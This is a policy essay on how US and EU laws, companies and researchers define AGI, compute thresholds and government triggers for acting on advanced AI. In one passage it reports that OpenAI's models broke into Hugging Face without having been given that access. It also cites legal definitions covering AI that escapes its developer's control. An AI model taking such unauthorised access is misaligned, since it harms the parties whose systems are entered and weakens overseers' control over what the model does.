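
| Text | Meaning of the term | What depends on it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China Commission, 2024 | AGI: at least as good as humans in all cognitive domains, and better than the sharpest minds at every task | A national programme to build it | Advice; Congress has not followed it |
| S. 2604, 2025 | AGI: "potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks" | The work of a Pentagon committee | Overtaken by Section 1535 |
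| Section 1535, 2025 | AGI: no definition | The work of the same committee, under another name | In force until the end of 2027 |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, 2025 | Superintelligence: matches humans at most tasks, works alone for long periods and might change itself to escape control | Plans for government control if it seems likely to arise | Not enacted |
| Harrigan's amendment, 2026 | AGI: expert-level in many domains, including weapons, hacking and self-improvement | A Pentagon "AGI Preparedness Initiative" | Proposed in June 2026 |

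The Commission's description contains two standards. A system that matched people at everything would meet the first, but only something close to superintelligence would meet the second. Anyone running the "Manhattan Project-like" programme the Commission wanted would need to know which standard it had to meet. Harrigan's amendment is more cautious and would only have the Pentagon assess whether a centralised, highly secure AGI project was worth having.

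Rounds' definition is much looser. A system needs only the "potential" to match human intelligence at "most" cognitive tasks, so someone could argue that the chatbots of 2023 qualified. Congress left this definition out of Section 1535 and took AGI out of the committee's name, which became the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee.

The missing definition does little harm to most of the committee's work. The committee's first duty is to write a policy for systems more advanced than any that exist, including those that "approach or achieve" AGI, so members don't need to agree on whether a particular system is AGI. They may find it harder to assess whether adversaries are pursuing AGI. Nearly every Chinese company that builds general-purpose models is pursuing it under Rounds' definition, but the Commission's stricter standard may cover only companies that aim to build superintelligence,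 such as Alibaba.

The committee has 13 named senior officials, plus representatives from other parts of the Pentagon. The department's second-in-command and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it jointly. It must meet at least every three months, and a report on its findings is due to Congress by 31 January 2027, with a public version. In a March letter, published in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy* (Sen. Jim Banks's office, 2026), Senator Jim Banks suggested more specific questions that officials can investigate without deciding what AGI is. He asked how far Chinese models trail American ones, whether AI could become so good at AI research that one country gained a lasting lead, and whether the US could detect AI development in secret Chinese data centres.

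Harrigan's definition reads like the list of dangerous abilities in a company's safety framework. The list is useful to a defence department, but AGI is an odd name for it, because a system could arguably have every ability on the list and still be unable to do ordinary work such as preparing a tax return. The amendment would also have the Pentagon define several tiers of AGI itself and keep the definitions up to date, which seems wiser than fixing a single definition in law.

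Hawley and Blumenthal's definition of superintelligence is closer to what others call AGI, since a system only has to match people on most tasks to meet it. The same system could therefore be AGI under Rounds' bill and superintelligence under theirs.

### Why laws count computing power

Most of the duties in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill apply to any system that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, whether or not it meets that definition, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

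An operation here is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. A common rule of thumb estimates the total by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) by the number of tokens (the pieces of text it trains on) and by six. A model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training text would need about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. That would put it above the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ but well below the American thresholds.

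President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used 10²⁶ as its threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California and New York used the same number in the laws they passed later that year, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the main AI bill before Congress, also uses it, and its definitions mention neither AGI nor superintelligence. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill with several colleagues in July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in a House committee. If it doesn't pass in the few weeks before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

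As a legal threshold, computing power has practical advantages over any definition of AGI. Developers can estimate it before training begins, so a duty can apply before there is a model to test. It also leaves lawyers less room to argue than a phrase like "most cognitive tasks", and unlike benchmark scores, it doesn't depend on the harness.

But computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Sarma and colleagues at RAND call such thresholds "crude" and treat them as a supplement to measures of capability. The same amount of computing power can produce models of very different ability, developers have a reason to stay just below the threshold, and outsiders often can't check the figures.

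A fixed compute threshold also covers more models each year as computing gets cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. A regulator might reasonably worry about supervising too many models, most of them unremarkable by then. The figures Anthropic released in December 2026 point to the opposite problem.

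### Leading models below the threshold

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that had advanced the state of the art, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. He attributes most of the recent growth in models' abilities to better algorithms, but still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

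*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks such as writing code. The disclosure therefore doesn't depend on a narrow way of counting. The post also quotes Anthropic's remark that many of the models used "considerably less" than 10²⁶.

Anthropic had led people to expect otherwise. In March 2025 it told Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ model but that future models would be much bigger, according to a note by Mollick quoted in Willison (2025). Some of them probably were. Anthropic's statement covers only "most" models, and a commenter on backslashN's post points out that Mythos and Fable could still have exceeded the threshold, while guessing that the Opus models from 4.5 to 4.8 fell below it.

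If that guess is right, the law has a large gap. In February 2026, Anthropic found it hard to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the company's own threshold for automated AI research. American law might not count a model as a "frontier model" even when its developer can barely rule out a serious danger.

The FRONTIER Act would still apply to Anthropic as a company if it had trained, or begun to train, even one model above the threshold. But many of the duties concern individual frontier models. For example, a developer would have to publish a report on a model's abilities and risks when it releases a frontier model, but not when it releases a smaller one, however capable. The secretary of commerce's emergency power to suspend a dangerous model would also be limited to frontier models.

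The EU's lower threshold would cover more of the Claude models, though perhaps not all of them, since "considerably less" than 10²⁶ could mean less than 10²⁵. It will also become too high as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three, which is below the EU's threshold.

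Whether a law can keep up depends on who may change the number:

- The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold. It can also designate a model that falls below it.
- Under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, the secretary of energy could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it.
- Under the FRONTIER Act, a new under secretary of commerce would review the threshold at least every two years, but could only raise it.

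The last rule, which prevents the under secretary from lowering the threshold, is strange because the bill also requires the under secretary to consider advances in both algorithms and hardware. Cheaper hardware is a reason to raise the threshold, since more small developers will cross it, but a dangerous model needs less computing as algorithms improve, which is a reason to lower it. The rule does protect small companies from sudden regulation, and Congress could still lower the threshold by passing another law.

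The disclosure also matters for proposed international agreements to slow AI down, many of which rely on monitoring the world's largest computing centres. backslashN argues that governments may not be able to monitor every centre big enough to train a dangerous model. This worry is reasonable, but one company's figures can't show how much computing its rivals would need, especially if they lack its algorithms.

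Kaplan mainly discussed a possible alternative measure, pretraining loss. It measures how well a model can compress text after the first stage of training, and lower is better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed in November that companies adopt common limits based partly on it, and not cross each one until they could better understand and monitor their models. Unlike a count of operations, loss reflects improvements in algorithms. But it doesn't reflect anything a model learns from reinforcement learning, so a model could become much better at hacking while its loss stayed the same. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

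### Money and harm as criteria

None of these laws relies on computing power alone. The EU AI Act aims at capability and uses computing power as the default evidence for it. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations has "high-impact capabilities", but the developer can try to rebut this. When the Commission designates other models, it can consider their benchmark results and number of users.

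American legislators have mostly added tests of company size. California's SB 53 applies its heavier duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains the FRONTIER Act's three tiers, whose dollar amounts are totals for the previous three years.

| Developer | Test | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or started to train, a model with over 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new frontier model; report serious safety incidents |
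| Large | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; have a yearly independent audit |
| Very large | Also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Give a government-licensed outside assessor continuing access |

Under these rules, a start-up that spent $300 million on a single model above the threshold would have to report on it but would not need a safety framework. This exemption keeps costs down for small companies, but a company's size doesn't reliably indicate how dangerous its models are.

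The bill comes closest to a capability test in its definition of "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model helping with a chemical, biological, nuclear or similar weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. If the secretary of commerce finds such a risk imminent, a final order can restrict the model for 90 days at a time, and violating the order can cost $10 million per violation per day.

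Large developers would also have to state the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could be that dangerous. The bill would therefore make the companies' voluntary safety frameworks mandatory. The companies would still choose the thresholds, subject to minimum standards from the under secretary.

The FRONTIER Act's list of catastrophic risks omits AI's ability to automate AI research, which many forecasters watch most closely. A rival draft, which Anthropic circulated in Congress and Politico published in October 2026, does include it. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, considers the draft's provisions on automated research an improvement on the FRONTIER Act, but the draft much weaker overall. Under the draft, assessors would need no licence, and the government would have to persuade a court before blocking a model.

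Both proposals would override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. If Congress passed either one, a badly chosen federal threshold would matter more, because states could no longer make up for it with stricter rules.

### Rehearsing the day after AGI

RAND has tried to find out what officials would do in a crisis caused by advanced AI. *"Day After" AGI Games* reports that RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations for policymakers, company leaders, academics and international partners. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes each scenario as both an acute crisis for the United States and a signpost on the way to a future transformed by AI. Someone playing the national security adviser leads a discussion in which the participants work out what the crisis means.

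RAND has used the same format for very different crises. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times, with participants acting as the president's most senior security committee and recommending a response. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran the Viral Uplift scenario ten times with 119 senior officials, analysts and subject experts. That scenario begins when a virus designed with AI is accidentally released and causes a global pandemic.

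Drawing on the 2024 exercises that Predd and colleagues describe, Sarma and colleagues report that advice varied with the definition of AGI and the expected warning time. Suppose two advisers read the same briefing. One thinks AGI means AI that can automate AI research and expects it in six months, so might want to put guards on the leading companies' computing centres immediately. The other thinks AGI means AI that can do most paid work and expects it in ten years, so recommends training more engineers.

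This evidence is limited because it comes from group discussions, and some participants may have chosen a definition to suit the policy they already preferred. It still suggests a practical step for the Pentagon's steering committee. The committee's members come from every branch of the armed forces, and the law that created it gives them no common definition of AGI. Before they debate what to do, each member could write down what they mean by AGI and when they expect it.

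Some of the crises don't require AGI. An AI that helped design a dangerous virus could cause a pandemic even if it couldn't do an office job. A government can prepare for that by strengthening its defences against disease and testing models for biological skills, however its officials define AGI.

### What should prompt a government to act?

Sarma and colleagues recommend different triggers for different policies. Governments should base security measures on what a model has been shown to do, because a model that can help design a pathogen is a concern even before anyone can buy it. They therefore need trusted access to unreleased models and staff who can test them. Officials should also check whether a new skill makes a difference in practice, since an attacker may face obstacles that a test leaves out. When in doubt, they should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines.

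Governments can wait for observed effects, such as job losses or wage changes, before they adjust labour policy. But they have to prepare in advance, because it can take years to pass laws and set up the administration for better unemployment insurance, retraining, and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs. Waiting for observed effects also assumes that disruption will unfold over years. If AI replaced many office workers within months, retraining might not help, because comparable new jobs might not appear in time.

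Support for research, computing infrastructure and training new experts should not wait for either kind of evidence, because research programmes take years to produce results and are costly to stop and restart whenever forecasts change.

Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers for rethinking a long timeline. One, AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks, may be close. By one account, METR's November update gave Astra a time horizon of about a working week. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months from Astra's release in September, it would reach two weeks around the end of 2026 and three weeks around the end of February 2027. Those dates assume a success rate of 50 per cent. Reaching the same horizons at 80 per cent would take longer, and Sarma and colleagues don't specify a rate. The other trigger, AI automating more than half of AI research, is harder to judge, because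 companies don't publish a standard measure of how much of their research AI does.

These triggers require only a review. Sarma and colleagues warn against "trip wires" that would automatically set off a particular policy. They argue that such thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people dispute their significance when AI crosses them, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully predict. AI has already passed professional exams and saturated benchmarks that were expected to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically.

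That is true of broad policy, but automatic triggers can work for narrower decisions. OpenAI restricted work on Astra because of a hacking threshold it had set before building the model. A government could similarly decide in advance that a certain test result would always lead to an outside inspection.

Reviews can quickly go out of date. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues listed five indicators for officials to watch and described the state of each. AI was then well below expert level on ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath, and had limited ability to carry out complex operations with security implications on its own. By November, the best scores on both benchmarks were above 90 per cent, and Astra had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in a browser with little human help. The report had warned that annual assessments might be too slow. The steering committee's quarterly meetings may be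 frequent enough, but the law requires only one report from it.

### The case against planning for short timelines

Advocates of early preparation usually argue that being caught unprepared would be worse than preparing too soon. If transformative AI arrived in the early 2030s, an unprepared government might face dangerous systems without safeguards and have to improvise its rules. A government that prepared in the 2020s would still have useful experts and testing facilities even if transformative AI didn't arrive until 2050.

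Sarma and colleagues also give the case against relying on this argument. Money spent on a speculative danger isn't available for present ones. Hasty regulation can favour large companies that can afford to comply, discourage developers from sharing their models openly, and prevent people from using AI for defence. These harms are easy to underestimate because they are spread out and slow to appear, and because nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued.

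The argument for preparing early can also justify almost any expense. Suppose a programme costs $1 billion and would prevent a $100 billion loss if AGI arrived by 2030. On average, it pays for itself if the chance of AGI by then is above 1 per cent. If the assumed loss is $10 trillion, a chance above 0.01 per cent is enough. No forecaster can tell 0.01 per cent from zero, so the decision then depends entirely on how large a loss people assume.

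Sarma and colleagues propose starting with measures that would be worthwhile on any timeline, such as hiring technical experts and building the capacity to test AI systems. They say officials should identify any policies that make sense only on a particular timeline and revisit them as evidence comes in. This approach works well for testing capacity, which costs little compared with what it might reveal. It helps less with decisions such as whether to make a company stop a training run. Stopping the run could prevent a disaster if the danger is near, but would waste a great deal of money and research if it isn't.

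## Is AGI a useful milestone at all?

By late 2026, the main contracts, company policies and laws on advanced AI relied mostly on dates, dangerous abilities or computing power instead of AGI. Some researchers would go further and stop treating AGI as a milestone at all. One group expects nothing sudden to happen when AI reaches AGI. Others object to AGI as a research goal, expect AI's abilities to stay too uneven for a single arrival date to matter, or think "general" means nothing until someone lists the tasks it covers.

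### Would anything happen on the day?

In their 2025 AI Snake Oil essay *AGI is not a milestone*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AGI with the atomic bomb. The bomb was a sensible milestone for the Manhattan Project because nobody could doubt that it had exploded, and because it affected the war almost at once. Narayanan and Kapoor think people would argue about whether AGI had arrived, since no level of ability stands out, and that even if people agreed it had, there would be no immediate effect on the world. The first prediction held up well in September 2026, when two executives announced AGI and experts disputed it.

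The second half has two premises. One is that AI changes the economy only when businesses adopt it, and that adoption takes decades because it requires useful products, trained workers, reorganised firms and new laws. Even in the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged below 3 per cent, and it was remarkable because it lasted so long. Narayanan and Kapoor had already called AI a "normal technology" in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so they don't expect AI's effects to be small.

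The other premise is that ability differs from power. Amodei's description of "powerful AI" includes proving theorems, which is an ability, and ordering materials, which is a power someone has to grant. However capable an AI is, it can't do a medical researcher's whole job if society won't let it run large experiments on people. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people can stay in control of AI at any level of ability by limiting what they allow it to do, and that a company's announcement of AGI should not change anyone's plans.

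The evidence on adoption is mixed. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 trial in which experienced programmers worked 19 per cent more slowly with AI tools but believed they had worked 20 per cent faster. They also cite Danish data that showed almost no effect on the labour market by early 2024. Both results come from much weaker models than today's, and economists would expect a long delay even from a technology that later transformed the economy. People who expect rapid change add that, unlike earlier technologies, a very capable AI could speed up its own adoption, for instance by learning a firm's procedures on the job.

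Some harms don't depend on adoption. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, no business had to adopt them first, and OpenAI had not chosen to give them that access. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that this was a failure of oversight, which companies can correct. But more capable models need better oversight, so some levels of ability call for action as soon as a model reaches them.

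Automated AI research could also have sudden effects without wide adoption, because abilities could grow quickly inside one company while the rest of the economy barely changed. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this, because research also needs data, computing power and new ideas, but they accept that they could be wrong and want early-warning systems. They point out that definitions of AGI don't capture this danger, since a system could count as AGI and still be far from improving itself, or be close to improving itself without counting as AGI. This is a good reason to track the automation of AI research instead of AGI, but it also implies that one milestone may matter a great deal.

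Even that milestone may not have a clear date. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, whose view Sarma and colleagues summarise, expects AI to speed up research slightly, then modestly, and only later dramatically. His "slow takeoff" is still fast by ordinary standards. The economy doubles over four years, growing about 19 per cent a year, before it first doubles in one. Anthropic's experience fits the gradual picture so far. The company announced in November that it had crossed its threshold for automated research, but it based this on its overall pace, so outsiders can't name the day it happened.

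### One word for many goals

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues against AGI as a research goal. It starts from the premise that researchers disagree about what AGI is because they want different things from AI. Using the same word then creates an "illusion of consensus", and nobody has to defend what they want. OpenAI's charter, for instance, defines AGI by economically valuable work. Putting economic value ahead of other kinds of value is a social choice, though the definition looks technical.

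They also think that a vague goal leads to bad science. Suppose a team tries a new method on 20 tasks, finds an improvement on three and reports a step towards AGI. Nobody had said beforehand which tasks would count, so no result could have been a failure. They call a related problem "generality debt". Developers who promise a system for every purpose can put off deciding what it is for, and engineers can't test it under normal working conditions if nobody has said what those are.

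In *How AI Fails Us* (2021), Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues had earlier criticised the pursuit of autonomous systems that outperform people. They argued that this pursuit rewards imitating humans over helping them and concentrates power in an engineering elite. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend setting many specific goals instead of one, including a wider range of people in choosing them, and dividing computing power more evenly among them.

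Researchers could instead keep AGI as a goal and define it better. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that Morris and colleagues avoided the illusion of consensus by openly comparing rival definitions, and they can't rule out that others will do the same. But they think the term has attracted too much hype for careful definitions to fix. The September announcements support this judgement about how people will use the term.

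A vague goal can also be useful because people can work toward it before they agree on the details. Researchers have held AGI conferences for nearly two decades without settling what AGI is, and Congress created a Pentagon committee to prepare for it without defining it. Hopes for AGI also help to justify spending on AI infrastructure, though they can't explain all of it. According to Sarma and colleagues, the largest technology companies were spending more than $300 billion a year on this infrastructure, whereas Cyc, the most ambitious single project of the 1980s AI boom, received about $500 million over a decade.

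This is a benefit only if the goal is worth the money. Sarma and colleagues note that the companies making the biggest investments often make the boldest forecasts, so the spending and the forecasts reinforce each other. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that a shared goal can be crucial in some cases, such as climate change, but AGI has no unit of measurement comparable to temperature. Their own suggestion for anyone who wants a single goal, "supporting and benefiting human beings", is even vaguer, and every AI company already says it is doing that.

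### If AI stays uneven

Many people expect jaggedness to be temporary. They think it will end when AI can replace any remote worker, or when AI can do AI research and fix its own weaknesses. Helen Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk from October 2025, accepts that they may be right but gives four reasons why it could last:

- Developers can train AI intensively where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics. Nobody can easily score a plan for a family's summer camps, although making one isn't intellectually difficult.
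- Some jobs depend on information that is hard to hand over. A programmer can paste code into a model, but Toner's colleague who manages a research centre's finances has to know which guidance is out of date and whom to ask for an exception.
- In some settings, people try to make the AI fail. A scientist's assistant has no opponent, but a military system does.
- Much work that looks purely mental depends on physical experience. An older scientist could advise Toner's husband, a chemist, by video call, but that advice would draw on decades of building and repairing equipment.

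A year later, the first reason looks strong. METR found in November 2026 that models were still poor at tasks that needed judgement, although their time horizon on programming tasks had grown quickly. The second reason has weakened a little because models can now operate awkward software through the screen, though they still have to work out whom to ask.

Toner thinks AI could disrupt a great deal soon and could eventually surpass people at everything, while remaining uneven along the way. She wants people to pay more attention to the order in which abilities arrive and the time between them. If those gaps last for years, no single date will separate the world before AGI from the world after it.

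AGI can still be defined for an uneven system. One definition that Sarma and colleagues describe requires AI to match the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. An uneven system doesn't meet this definition until its last important weakness is gone, so the definition remains coherent. Coey (2026) observes in *On Jaggedness* that some people judge AI by its best performance and others by its worst, and that this choice tends to go with how capable they think AI is. Using a definition that requires success at every task means judging AI by its worst performance.

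But such a milestone comes late. Suppose AI reaches expert level at programming in 2026, at drug design in 2029 and at managing disputes among suppliers in 2041. Under the strict definition, AGI arrives in 2041, 12 years after a government needed safeguards against misuse of drug design. The date would instead help answer whether any desk work will be left that people do better. Requiring only "most" tasks would bring the date forward, but it would then depend on which tasks are on the list.

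### What the theorems prove

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Angshul Majumdar treats "this system is AGI" as an incomplete statement. The full version is AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B), where A is the system, T is a set of tasks, μ is the weight given to each task, Π is the scoring rule and B is the budget of time, computing power and other resources. Majumdar proves several theorems about such statements and concludes that an AGI forecast is a "category error" if it leaves out the tasks and how to evaluate them.

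The first theorem is that a system can be AGI under one set of task weights and not under another. This is true, but the proof gives all the weight to a single task, first one the system does well and then one it does badly. It doesn't show that two sensible lists of a thousand tasks would lead to different classifications of the same system.

Majumdar also claims that arbitrarily small changes to the task weights can stop a system from being AGI, but the proof only covers changes larger than the share of failures that the definition allows. Larch, the invented office system, fails six of its 100 tasks and may fail ten. Disqualifying it would require replacing at least five tasks it passes with ones it fails. A tiny change can disqualify only a system that is right at the pass mark. The proof of a similar theorem about robustness works only if the definition allows no failures.

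Another result supports the other side. Majumdar shows that the lowest weighted average a system can get, under any choice of weights, is its score on its worst task. So a system that passes every task on a list also passes under every weighting. A definition that requires passing every task therefore needs a list but no weights. Majumdar accepts that such definitions are well defined but rejects them because adding one impossible task would disqualify any system. This is a good objection to an open-ended list, but not to a fixed one, such as the desk jobs that people did in 2025.

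Majumdar's most dramatic theorem is that no program can examine the description of any system and always decide correctly whether it is AGI. It follows from Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that covers most questions about what programs do, including whether a program will ever print a particular word. Engineers still test software despite this limit, and they can test an AI system by running it on each task in a finite list, with a time limit. Majumdar's theorem also doesn't prevent AI from improving itself, because a developer only needs to see that the new version does better, not prove that it is AGI.

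A less striking theorem with more practical value limits the gap between a system's average score on tasks it has practised and its average score on new tasks of the same kind. On average, the gap is at most √(2I/n), where n is the number of practice tasks and I measures how much the system has absorbed from those particular tasks. If the system has never seen them, I is zero and the measured score is right on average, which is a mathematical argument for keeping test questions private.

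Majumdar is still right that anyone who claims or predicts AGI should state the tasks, the scoring and the resources. The executives' September announcements didn't state these. The Metaculus questions mostly do, so forecasts based on them are not category errors, even if the questions use badly chosen tasks.

### Marketing, and the refusal to define

Companies have good commercial reasons to talk about AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that part of their market value may rest on promises to build it, so a company could gain by declaring some future system to be AGI and lose heavily by not doing so. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) makes a similar criticism of the older and broader term "AI". When John McCarthy and colleagues proposed a summer project on "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s, they needed a label that would cover diverse problems and appeal to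 funders. Bender argues that the label still makes unrelated technologies, such as chess programs and protein prediction, look like a single technology. But researchers have organised a field around it for 70 years, so the fact that a term was chosen partly to attract funding doesn't prove that it is useless.

Marketing also doesn't explain why Microsoft accepted a contract under which it could lose rights when OpenAI reached AGI. In *Why there is no AGI*, a personal newsletter, natlikethat treats the removal of that clause in April 2026 as a sign that the industry is dismantling the term. But a little over four months later, OpenAI's president welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". The company seems to want to use the term in its publicity but not in its contracts, which supports the critics' suspicion better than the term's origin does.

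The opposite complaint is that critics who refuse to define AGI can never be wrong about it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues deliberately leave AGI undefined because their subject is the disagreement over it. That is reasonable in a paper about goals, but a paper that doesn't define AGI can't be used to argue that AGI is far away. Kagan-Kans (2026) argues more broadly in *The left is missing out on AI* that the political left has mocked AI without engaging seriously with it. The article quotes Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who says the left has "completely abdicated" its role in discussing humanity's long-term future. Achiam has an interest in the matter, and declining to discuss AI is a different fault from declining to define AGI.

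Some sceptics do make falsifiable claims. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a dated forecast and reasons for it. One reason was that leading models did badly on the first two ARC-AGI benchmarks. That is no longer true, though the forecast may still prove correct. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI's economic effects will take decades could also be proved wrong. The charge of unfalsifiability fits Brockman and Huang at least as well as it fits the critics, since neither executive said what evidence would show that AGI had not arrived.

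### The debate in November 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor have since founded a non-profit research organisation, STABL, with Rishi Bommasani. Their announcement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), sorts opinions by whether people take AI's power to transform society seriously and whether they take the obstacles to that transformation seriously.

One camp, which includes many chief executives of AI companies, expects superintelligence to remove the obstacles. Some of the industry's strongest critics share that assumption, so they concentrate on slowing AI down. The opposite camp treats existing professions and rules as fixed and wants AI to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues want more work that takes both AI and the obstacles seriously. In medicine, for example, the first camp expects AI to cure nearly all diseases quickly, and the second replies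 that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues would ask how to make the trials faster, perhaps by doing some of the testing in computer simulations. The example shows why pointing out an obstacle shouldn't end the discussion, though people in either camp might not accept these descriptions of their views.

The two sides are closer than they were in 2025. Kapoor and colleagues call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. The first question on their research agenda is how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. In the 2025 essay, that possibility was mainly a concession. They still expect the speed of human and organisational change to determine how quickly AI changes society.

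Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic covers only well-specified tasks, so it doesn't contradict this result. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models, and a run of accepted papers would be strong evidence against their view of AI research.

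### Which replacements would change a decision?

Replacing the concept of AGI is worthwhile if the new concept would lead somebody to act differently. Several of the proposals would do that, but others mainly rename AGI.

| Replacement | What someone could do with it | Changes a decision? |
|---|---|---|
| "The AGI era" | Nothing, because it has no pass mark | No |
| "Powerful AI" (Amodei) | Plan for the system described, but not tell when it has arrived | Partly |
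| Benefiting human beings (Blili-Hamelin and colleagues) | Very little, because almost any project could claim it | No |
| Many specific research goals (Blili-Hamelin and colleagues) | Divide computing power among them and drop those that fail | Yes |
| Stated tasks, scoring and resources (*The Relativity of AGI*) | Settle a forecast or enforce a contract | Yes |
| The order in which abilities arrive (Toner) | Protect the most exposed fields first | Yes |
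| Measures of adoption (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Fund training and better use of existing AI | Yes |
| Automation of AI research | Tighten security or start an outside review | Yes |

The last two can lead to opposite conclusions. The United States restricts exports of AI hardware to slow China's progress, and Narayanan and Kapoor think this delays China by a few months at most. If adoption over decades determines who benefits from AI, a few months hardly matter, and the government would do better to help businesses use the AI they already have. If automated research determines the outcome, the same few months could be valuable. A country whose companies improve their models at twice the normal rate makes a year of ordinary progress in six months, and may be able to use those gains to go even faster.
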